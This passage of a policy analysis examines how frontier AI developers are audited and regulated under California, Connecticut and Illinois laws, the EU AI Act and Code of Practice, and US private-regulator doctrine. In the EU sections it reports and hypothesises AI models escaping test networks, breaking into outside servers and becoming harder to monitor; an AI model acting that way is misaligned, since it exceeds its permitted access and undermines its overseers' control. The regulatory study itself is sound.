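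Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It regulates anyone who audits the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so AB 1405 would probably cover an audit of whether they did. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering.

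Under AB 1405, the auditor's report must state whether the company has followed its internal safety standards, where these fall within the audit's scope. An auditor who examined the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model in the dispute between OpenAI and the Midas Project, might therefore have to decide whether OpenAI's framework required the disputed safeguards. But AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report only to the company, and neither of them has to publish it or send it to the Attorney General. A developer could learn that its auditor thought it had broken its framework and not disclose this. The auditor must keep the supporting records for ten years, so a later investigator might still find out.

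The state has more power over auditors than auditors have over developers. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct. The agency can investigate and remove the auditor from the registry, after giving the auditor notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. After 2029, an auditor removed from the registry would lose its business in California compliance audits. Licensed accountants are an exception, because the state's accountancy board handles complaints against them.

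California regulates AI auditors closely but requires few audits. Earlier versions of several state AI bills, including SB 53, contained audit requirements, but California had enacted none of those requirements by the time of the SB 813 hearing. Business groups argued that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no settled standards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules about who may audit and how. SB 813 and AB 1405 start to supply those rules. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that she saw them as a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement but called the California laws a step in the right direction.

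### Connecticut's incentive and Illinois's duty

Connecticut's law offers companies a clearer reward than California's, where an audit could help either side in court. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Connecticut's Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards that the state sets. Companies volunteer, and those that pass can use the result as "evidentiary support" in civil cases. AI Frontiers also reports that certification would help a company in court without shielding it completely.

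Capping the number of verifiers at five makes them easier for the department to watch and gives developers fewer places to look for a lenient one. But the department may be slow to drop a bad verifier if it has only four others. The scheme is also a pilot, so it could end without anyone deciding that it had failed.

Illinois's SB 315 makes annual independent audits mandatory from 2028 for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Like California's SB 53, it also requires them to publish and follow a safety framework. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which described the bill shortly before it became law, the auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls.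 The Illinois Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can see the report, while the developer gives the public a high-level summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

No Illinois agency licenses these auditors, so they aren't IVOs in the sense used in California and Connecticut. Kalkar and colleagues note that the law requires the auditors to be competent and financially independent of frontier companies. Since the developer hires the auditor, "financially independent" presumably means the auditor has no financial interest in the company beyond its fee.

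| | California | Connecticut | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire a verifier? | No | No | Yes, every year from 2028, if it is a large frontier developer |
| Who approves the verifier? | Government Operations Agency | Department of Consumer Protection | No designated agency |
| What does the verifier judge? | An AI system's risks, or a company's controls for complying with state law | Whether an AI system meets standards set by the state | Whether the developer has substantially complied with the act |
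| What legal use does the result have? | The audit is relevant but not conclusive in lawsuits over harm | It supports a verified company in civil cases | State officials can read the report |

### Evidence or interpretation

Kalkar and colleagues want an IVO's findings to be "evidence, not verdicts". The IVO would test the system and report the results, and a regulator, court, insurer or buyer would decide how to respond. There is a good democratic argument for this division, since voters can't remove a private auditor who gets a hard policy question wrong.

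The division is difficult to maintain when the question is whether a company followed a rule. An Illinois auditor might face a disagreement like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, about whether a framework's extra safeguards apply only to models with long-range autonomy. The auditor could establish what the model did in tests and which safeguards were in place. But to say that the developer "substantially complied", it would have to accept or reject the developer's reading of the clause. It could instead set out both readings and explain what each implies, which would stay within its role but might leave the required question unanswered.

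The auditor's reading would not be binding. But if the Illinois Attorney General accepted the report and no court considered the clause, that reading would be the only outside interpretation available. The next year's auditor would probably start from it, and other developers' auditors might copy it if the published summary gave enough detail. It could become established without any official having chosen it. If two auditors read similar clauses differently, developers would have a reason to hire the one whose reading they preferred.

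### The developer as customer

AI Frontiers' main objection to current IVO proposals is that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Kalkar and colleagues explain that this gives verifiers a reason to be lenient, because they want repeat business. Credit rating agencies had a similar incentive before the 2008 financial crisis.

California's ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't stop a developer from leaving a verifier after a harsh report. A verifier with four frontier clients paying equal fees could then lose a quarter of its income the following year. Frontier AI has few large developers, so a specialist verifier may find it hard to replace a client.

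One defence of the arrangement is that a developer wanting to reassure its customers, insurers or a jury needs a verifier they trust, so a verifier known to approve everything would attract little business. This works if those audiences can recognise careless work, but they will often see only a summary of a confidential, highly technical assessment. A developer that only needs to satisfy a legal duty may also not care whether they find it persuasive.

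The experts' careers also tie them to developers. Kalkar and colleagues report that the small group of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with frontier companies' staff and existing contractors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard terms of engagement that stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between auditing and industry. AB 1405 covers part of this. Someone who worked on the subject of the audit for the company can't audit it for 12 months, and an auditor can't seek or negotiate a job with the company while working on the audit. An earlier version also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, but the enacted law doesn't, so an auditor can apply for a job there as soon as the audit is finished. A longer ban would make that harder, but it would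 also discourage some of the few people able to do the work.

### Remedies and their costs

Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers pay for verification but not choose the verifier. A fund administrator would assign the work through a committee whose members serve fixed terms and recuse themselves when they have a conflict of interest. Independent verification organizations (IVOs) would bid by submitting evaluation plans, and the committee would compare prices only among those with adequate expertise and security. A developer could challenge an assignment because of a documented conflict or a gap in the IVO's qualifications, but not because it expected a harsh report.

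Assigning an evaluator would take time, and Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at leading laboratories. A tender followed by security checks could use up much of that. The committee might also make a worse choice than a conscientious developer, who knows where its system is weak and which specialists could test it properly. And with so few evaluators, strict conflict-of-interest rules might leave the committee with only one candidate.

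The money would come from a pooled fund, which Rosenbacke and colleagues also favour. A statute would make developers pay fees in advance, scaled to the work their models require, and the administrator would pay IVOs for completing agreed stages, whatever they found. A protected reserve would cover repeat tests and incident investigations. Neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto these tests and investigations.

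This would require a new levy and a permanent institution to collect it. The institution would need its own staff, an annual audit and an outside body to approve its budget. Careful developers would pay along with careless ones, and some developers would probably pass the cost on to customers. The fund would make a verifier less dependent on any single client, but the money would still come from the industry, which could lobby the legislature to keep the fees low.

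Even a well-paid, independent verifier can do little if the developer withholds evidence, so Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitration authority for disputes over access. A developer that objected to a request could offer an alternative, such as a summary in place of raw records. If the two sides couldn't agree, the authority would make a final, legally binding decision. It could, for example, order a developer to hand over its tests of a model's autonomy, but it couldn't decide whether the framework's clause depended on autonomy. Disagreements about the findings themselves would go to a separate panel of IVOs for an independent opinion, and any that remained unresolved would stay on the record.

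Binding arbitration could delay an urgent assessment and expose sensitive material to more people. A mistaken order could permanently compromise trade secrets or security details. The authority would also need experts who understand both the technology and the security risk, and they are scarce. A simpler measure is to let verifiers report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. This prevents developers from securing a pass by withholding records, but it doesn't give verifiers access to those records.

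AI Frontiers prefers mandatory liability insurance for developers. An insurer that underestimates a model's risks pays the resulting claims from its own capital, so it has a reason to hire strict assessors and charge careless developers more. The insurer could also gain interpretive authority, since a developer that needs a policy to operate would have to accept the insurer's view of which safeguards are adequate or find another insurer.

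The obvious cost is the premium, which may be little better than a guess because insurers have hardly any history of catastrophic AI losses. Insurers also have the least incentive to prevent the worst accidents. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, a $50 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $1 billion one, so it gains nothing by preventing the additional damage. It also has little reason to prevent harm that no victim could prove in court was caused by the model. Some insurers may not want to cover AI developers at all. Brundage and colleagues mention that insurers had asked governments to rule on exclusions for AI risks, and urge governments to settle those requests quickly. If a legislature made insurance compulsory and no company would sell it, the state would have to stop the developers, waive the requirement or cover the risk with public money.

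## The EU AI Office, the Code of Practice and European standards

The European Union leaves the final decision about a frontier developer's safety duties to public institutions, not to verifiers hired by the developer. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them through its AI Office, and the Court of Justice of the European Union can overrule the Commission. The Act states the duties briefly, so much of the detail comes from a voluntary Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines.

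### The duties in the Act

Article 53 applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the article's requirements, including technical documentation, a copyright policy and a published summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. Under Article 51, the Commission presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 52, a provider can argue that its model's particular characteristics mean it poses no such risk, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains.

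Article 55(1) requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article doesn't state how much risk may remain after mitigation or how good an evaluation has to be.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer's framework is evidence of how it meets a duty that legislators wrote, whereas under California's SB 53 the framework is itself the rule. If a developer changes "will" to "may" in its framework, the Commission can still ask whether the weaker version satisfies Article 55.

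### The Code and the guidelines

Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage codes of practice that spell out these duties. Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice after consulting companies, researchers and civil society, and the EU published it on July 10, 2025 (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of systemic-risk models. Its ten commitments include writing a safety framework, following it, and giving the AI Office a report on each new model.

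The Code is much more specific than the Act. For example, Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while the Code sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. On August 1, 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate for showing compliance with the Act.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain which companies the duties cover and how the Commission plans to enforce them. The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines still have some legal weight, because in competition cases EU judges have held the Commission to its own guidelines unless it had a good reason to depart from them.

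| Source of the rule | Who writes it | Effect on a developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Parliament and Council | Binding |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts, after consultation | Voluntary, but a recognised way to show compliance |
| Guidelines | Commission | Not binding, but they indicate how the Commission will act |
| Enforcement decision | Commission, through the AI Office | Binding on the developer it addresses, unless a court suspends or annuls it |
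| Judgment | Court of Justice | Final on what EU law means |

### What signing changes

A developer that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance. The developer gives the AI Office the framework and model reports that the Code describes, and the Office checks them against the Code's commitments. The Commission has promised in its guidelines to focus on whether signatories keep those commitments. If it fines a signatory, Article 101 requires it to take the commitments into account when setting the amount.

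But codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026. The Commission could therefore find that a signatory had followed the Code and still breached Article 55, though this would be awkward after it had judged the Code adequate. Breaking the Code isn't automatically an infringement of the Act either, but mainly deprives the developer of its easiest evidence of compliance.

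Arab 48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the Code's signatories. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Under Article 55(2), a provider that follows neither a code nor a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. The guidelines suggest that the provider compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and they warn that the provider may receive more requests for information.

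The Code has some influence even over companies that rejected it. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office expects providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters another way. The Act is more permissive, because non-signatories must meet its legal duties but need not follow the chapters. A company with a different but equally good method could insist on that distinction, but it would have to persuade officials who had spent a year comparing everyone else with the Code.

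### The power to give a code general validity

Until July 2026, the Commission could have given the Code a stronger legal status under Article 56(6). A Commission page about a separate code, on labelling AI-generated content, describes the procedure. The AI Office and the AI Board would assess the code and publish their assessment, and the Commission could then approve it through an implementing act, a binding measure on which a committee of member states votes. Approval would give the code "general validity within the EU". The Act didn't define what that meant for a company that refused to sign, but approval would probably have made the Code harder to dismiss as a private agreement between the Commission and its signatories.

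The Digital Omnibus abolished the Commission's power to give a code general validity, but the Commission must still assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish the result. Parliament and the Council reasoned that a code with limited legal effect didn't need formal approval, though they could equally have concluded that it needed more legal effect.

The amendment also left Article 55(2) referring to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure no longer exists. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the Omnibus states that providers should be able to rely on codes that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The recital cites Article 54(2), which concerns providers' representatives in the EU, apparently by mistake for Article 55(2), but a judge would probably overlook the error.

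The Commission can still write detailed binding rules, but only after a voluntary route has failed. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, Article 56(9) lets the Commission adopt common rules for carrying out the duties. Article 41 lets it adopt "common specifications" if standards bodies refuse its request for a standard, miss the deadline or deliver something unsuitable. Both measures require a vote by the member states' committee.

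### A disagreement about a serious incident

The Code's ninth commitment, on reporting serious incidents, shows how these sources interact. Suppose a signatory runs a hacking test on a model it already sells in Europe. The model escapes the test network, guesses a weak password on a server in Lyon, reads some of a software company's files and changes nothing. The developer fixes the flaw in its test network and tells the software company but not the AI Office. Two months later a newspaper reports the break-in.

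Under the Code, signatories must report a "serious cybersecurity breach" within five days of learning that their model was involved. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the Code's open questions, and this uncertainty gives providers some leeway. The developer argues that the breach wasn't serious because nobody lost anything. The AI Office replies that a model breaking into a stranger's server against its operator's wishes is serious whatever it does there.

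The Office can't fine the developer just for misreading the Code, so it has to show that the developer broke the Act. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Reading a few files doesn't fit this definition well, unless they contained personal data, in which case the Office could rely on the part about fundamental rights. The developer has the better argument on the wording. The Office's best answer is that the developer chose to comply with Article 55 by following the Code, which expressly treats some cybersecurity breaches as reportable.

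The Office would establish the facts by sending a request for information under Article 91. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that a provider risks a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and that the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

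The dispute might well end before then. Under Article 93, the developer can offer commitments in a "structured dialogue", and the Commission can make them binding. The developer might promise to report any unauthorised access to an outsider's computer, without admitting that it had to report this incident. If other developers made similar promises, the AI Office's interpretation would spread without a court ruling that it was correct.

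If the developer refused to settle and the Commission fined it, the developer could sue in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges would decide what "serious incident" means without deferring to the Commission. They usually defer more to the Commission on complex technical assessments, such as how dangerous a model is. They could also cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

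A court challenge could take a long time. The Commission fined Google in June 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and the Court of Justice gave its final judgment in September 2024. A lawsuit doesn't suspend the Commission's decision unless a court orders it, so the developer might have to follow the Commission's reading for years before learning whether it was right. Parliament and the Council could change the definition sooner. The Omnibus took less than eight months from the Commission's proposal to adoption.

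### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, with a longer transition for models already on the market. The Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that these powers include evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined €600 million, far above SB 53's maximum.

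According to Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mondaq reports that one set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office. Another set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building secure environments where it could test advanced models itself.

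On November 6, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents such as the Hugging Face attack and the break-ins by Anthropic's models during tests. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that these didn't give her the whole picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she added that companies themselves were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing.

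The companies' replies arrived on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of early December, the Commission had not announced any infringement or fine.

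Any proceedings will involve a difficult question about the Act's scope, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had raised in October. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose model excludes models at that stage. If an escaped model was unreleased, its developer can argue that the Act didn't yet apply to it, which would be similar to the earlier dispute over the word "release" in a safety framework.

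The Commission has a reasonable reply, because Article 55(1)(b) expressly covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development. Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. But the two provisions are hard to reconcile, because the word "development" in Article 55 would have very little effect if the research exemption in Article 2(8) covered every dangerous test before release, and the exemption would give frontier developers little protection if Article 55 covered every such test. The Commission has a stronger case on models that were already on sale at the time, and it might prefer to start with those.

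Virkkunen has also read the duty to test broadly, telling reporters in Lisbon that the AI Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts. Article 55(1)(a) requires evaluations and adversarial testing but doesn't mention external experts, and a recital lists internal and external testing as alternatives. The requirement to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions, comes from the Code. If the Commission enforced her reading against a company that hadn't signed the Code, the company would have a good case in court.

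### What a harmonised standard would add

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that one of three private European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) writes at the Commission's request. If the body accepts the formal request, a committee drafts the text, consults the public and puts it to a vote of national standards bodies. The Commission then checks the standard against its request and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

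Once a standard is published, a developer that follows it gets a presumption of conformity under Article 40. If a standard specified how to test a model for dangerous hacking skills and a developer followed it, the Commission would have to presume that the developer had met that part of its duty to evaluate the model. It could rebut the presumption only by showing that the developer hadn't followed the standard or that the standard fell short of the Act. Signatories to the Code get no such presumption. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so a standard on hacking tests wouldn't help a developer accused of neglecting biological risks.

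No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to exist yet. The standards bodies are also late with those for "high-risk" AI systems, such as the ones employers use to screen job applicants. In the Omnibus, Parliament and the Council cited these delays when they postponed the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, to August 2028. Private organisations thus helped delay a public law by not finishing their work. The duties for general-purpose models were not postponed, partly because the Code was available in the meantime.

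### How private standards became part of EU law

For decades it was unclear whether EU judges could interpret standards that private bodies had written. The Court of Justice faced the question in *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), a dispute about a youth centre in Dublin whose floors and walls had cracked. The builder had bought crushed rock from Irish Asphalt to put under the floors, and the rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. Irish Asphalt's liability depended partly on a harmonised standard for such materials, so Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret it.

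The Court held that the standard "forms part of EU law", although a private body had written it and companies didn't have to use it. It stressed that the Commission had requested the standard and supervised its preparation, that an EU directive limited what it could contain, and that its publication in the Official Journal had legal effects. National courts can therefore ask the Court of Justice what a harmonised standard means. In this case, though, the presumption attached to the standard didn't determine whether the rock was good enough under Irish sales law.

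In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), two nonprofits had asked the Commission for copies of four standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused because the standards bodies held copyright and earned money by selling them. The Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It reasoned that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them, and that this created an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. The court didn't decide whether the standards were eligible for copyright.

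If a harmonised standard defined "serious cybersecurity breach", the public could read the definition for free, and a national court could ask the Court of Justice what it meant. The Code is already free to read, but its legal status is less certain. It creates no presumption of conformity and has no reference in the Official Journal, so judges may not regard it as part of EU law in the way they would a harmonised standard. They could still consider its meaning when reviewing a fine that relied on it.

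Both judgments had drawbacks. After *James Elliott*, the Commission checked standards more strictly before publishing references to them, and industry groups complained of delays. Free access also threatens income that helps pay for drafting standards.

### What the Commission can hand to others

EU law limits how far the Commission may delegate its powers. In the leading case, *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), an Italian steel company successfully challenged its bill for a levy on steelmakers that subsidised imported scrap. The High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two private bodies in Brussels run the scheme.

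The Court held that an authority can't delegate powers wider than its own or free the recipient from duties that bind the authority, such as giving reasons. The authority may delegate "clearly defined executive powers" whose use it can strictly review against objective criteria, but not broad discretion to make policy, because the recipient's choices would then replace those of the institution that the treaty made responsible.

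In 2014, the Court let the EU delegate more power in a case about short selling, which is selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. An EU regulation let an EU agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority, ban the practice in emergencies. The United Kingdom argued that this gave the agency too much discretion. The Court disagreed because the agency could act only against a serious threat to financial markets that national regulators had not adequately addressed, and had to consult others first and review each ban at least every three months. The Court also distinguished the agency from the private bodies in *Meroni* because EU legislators had created it and courts could review its decisions.

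The AI Office avoids the problem because it is part of the Commission. Article 88 gives the power over general-purpose models to the Commission, so renaming or reorganising the Office would not reduce its authority. But *Meroni* would restrict a European version of the independent verification organizations that California and Connecticut are setting up. A private verifier could run a defined test and report the score, but if the Commission let it decide how much systemic risk Europeans should accept, a developer could argue that the verifier was making policy. American law also limits delegation to private bodies, but for different reasons.

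The AI Act and the Omnibus stay within this limit. Under Article 92, the Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but the Commission decides what to do about the results. For certain high-risk AI systems, the Omnibus has the Commission entrust tests to approved private bodies acting on its behalf. The Commission may withdraw the task "with immediate effect" from a body that performs badly.

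### Who shapes the rules

A private body with no formally delegated power can still have a great deal of influence, because officials may adopt what it writes. Akin's *EU Takes Steps to Develop General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) notes that the Act encourages the AI Office to seek contributions to a code from model providers, civil society, industry and academics. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records that the experts who led the drafting invited written comments from participants and observers. A frontier developer can comment more thoroughly than a small charity, because it can pay several people to answer every draft, while the charity may have one person for all of AI policy.

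Standards bodies raise a similar concern. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards about rules for fairness and bias in language models. The experts respected the established international bodies for their procedures and past work, but saw problems with participation, values and the speed of the technology. Roberts and Ziosi also found little public data on who proposes and drafts standards. Their evidence concerns fairness, not catastrophic risk, but a committee deciding how much risk is acceptable would face the same problem with values.

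They conclude that such bodies should handle well-understood issues and leave the newest technical questions to more agile institutions working with them. In the EU, that might mean a harmonised standard for what an incident report contains, while methods for testing whether a model will evade control stay in the Code, which experts can revise more quickly. Ziosi was one of the vice-chairs who drafted the Code, so she knows its faster process first-hand and may also favour it.

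Defenders of the system reply that the Commission and the Court have the final say. The Commission decides whether to request a standard and whether to publish a reference to it, and it can withdraw the reference later. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a standard. The Commission also assesses the Code and can act against a signatory that uses it to excuse noncompliance. The Court can interpret Article 55 differently from the Code, however much developers may have influenced the text.

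This is a good answer to the charge that private bodies make the law, but it does less to address the worry about influence, because the Commission can reject a weak test only if its staff can tell that it is weak. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Parliament and the Council evidently shared some of this concern, because the Omnibus entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", though it doesn't specify a budget or a number of staff.

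The Commission's control also depends on its willingness to use it. Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings could worsen relations with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The Commission negotiates over trade and defence as well as enforcing the AI Act, and it can decide not to open a case. The Court of Justice can't correct a lenient reading of Article 55 until someone with the right to sue does so, and a developer that benefits from the leniency has no reason to sue.

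## Private regulators under US law: FINRA, horse racing and a stock exchange's AI rules

US law also limits the powers that a government may give to private bodies, but Congress has given some of them powers that the EU's *Meroni* rule would probably forbid. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit corporation, is a self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body paid for by an industry that writes and enforces rules for its members. FINRA fines US stockbrokers who break its rules and can drive a firm out of business.

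In 2026 FINRA became a popular model for regulating AI. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) lists Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as supporters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring such a body in September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). How far such a body could lawfully bind a developer depends on a series of court cases about coal, telephone subsidies and horse racing.

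### How FINRA binds brokers

Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one open to ordinary brokers. FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms and 600,000 people. A firm that FINRA expels usually has to close, whereas an AI developer that disagrees with a California verifier can hire another or operate without one.

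FINRA drafts its own rules and files them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the markets. The SEC publishes each proposal for comment and must approve it if it is consistent with the securities laws. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative. FINRA has more freedom when it interprets an existing rule. It can file a statement of what the rule means, and that statement can govern its members at once, before the SEC has considered it. The SEC then has 60 days to suspend it.

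Membership also gives FINRA access to evidence. Its rules require firms and their staff to hand over records and answer questions, and it can bar a broker who refuses. California's Attorney General has no comparable power over OpenAI.

The SEC did not always supervise private regulators this closely. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recounts that Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves in 1934. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC soon afterwards, wanted the government to hold its power in reserve, like a loaded shotgun "behind the door" that he hoped it would never use. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress made more of the private regulators' rules and disciplinary decisions subject to the SEC's approval or review. FINRA and its predecessor kept their expertise and most of the daily work.

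### One broker's forged receipts

In 2006 John Saad, who worked for a brokerage firm in Atlanta, claimed expenses for a business trip to Memphis that he hadn't taken. He had stayed at a hotel in Atlanta instead and forged the receipts. His employer found out and fired him.

One rule requires brokers to observe "high standards of commercial honor and just and equitable principles of trade". The rule doesn't mention expenses, but FINRA's enforcement staff decided that cheating an employer violated it and filed a complaint against Saad. A FINRA hearing panel barred him from working for any member firm. Such panels normally consist of a FINRA-employed hearing officer and two people from the industry. Saad appealed to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which upheld the bar. Under FINRA's rules, an appeal to the SEC suspends a fine but not a bar, so a barred broker stays out of the industry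 unless the SEC intervenes.

The SEC reviews the evidence for itself and can cancel or reduce a sanction that it finds excessive, but it can't increase one. It upheld Saad's bar in 2010, and he appealed to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In 2013 the court sent the case back because the SEC had ignored facts that might count in his favour, such as the fact that his employer had fired him before any regulator noticed. The court sent it back again in 2017 so that the SEC could consider a new Supreme Court decision on what counts as a penalty. It upheld the bar in 2020, fourteen years after the invented trip.

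Saad challenged the severity of the bar but didn't dispute that he had broken the rule, so FINRA's reading of "commercial honor" stood. Outside review twice forced the SEC to reconsider, but it did little for him in the meantime. If an AI developer's challenge to a ban took as long, its model would be worthless by the end, even if the developer won.

### From coal to telephone subsidies

The private nondelegation doctrine forbids the US government from giving unsupervised governmental power to a private body. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine's basic limits to two coal disputes.

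*Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936) concerned a law in which Congress based miners' minimum wages and maximum hours on agreements between the largest coal producers and the mine workers in each district. Smaller producers had to follow agreements they had not made. A large company with modern machinery could have accepted a wage that would ruin a rival that needed more workers. The Supreme Court called the arrangement "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave power to private persons whose interests might conflict with those of their competitors. The Court held that the law violated the smaller producers' right to due process.

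Congress tried again, and the Court upheld part of the new scheme in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940). Boards of producers now proposed minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. An industry may therefore draft its own rules if public officials decide whether the rules take effect.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court said more about how closely officials must review a private body's work. Telephone carriers pay into a fund that subsidises telecommunications services. A private company works out the fund's expenses and projects the carriers' revenues, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses its figures to set the payments. The challengers complained that the FCC merely rubber-stamped the figures. The Court answered that it is enough if the figures can't take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless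 of how freely given". But the FCC also appoints the company's board and approves its budget, and a court could be stricter with a more independent private body.

These decisions help a private body that wants to write rules, but they don't settle how much it may do to punish people who break them.

### Racehorses and the power to punish

In 2020 the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act gave a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises the Authority. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* explains that the FTC could at first review the Authority's rules but not the policy judgments behind them. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held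 the act unconstitutional because the Authority made the final decisions on policy.

Congress amended the act within weeks. The FTC can now cancel, add to or change the Authority's rules for policy reasons, but the rules bind the industry until it does. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky and three other states, upheld the amended act in 2023. The Fifth Circuit agreed in 2024 that the amendment had fixed the problem with rulemaking, but it found the Authority's enforcement powers unconstitutional. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set these rulings aside and told the courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*, but they disagreed again.

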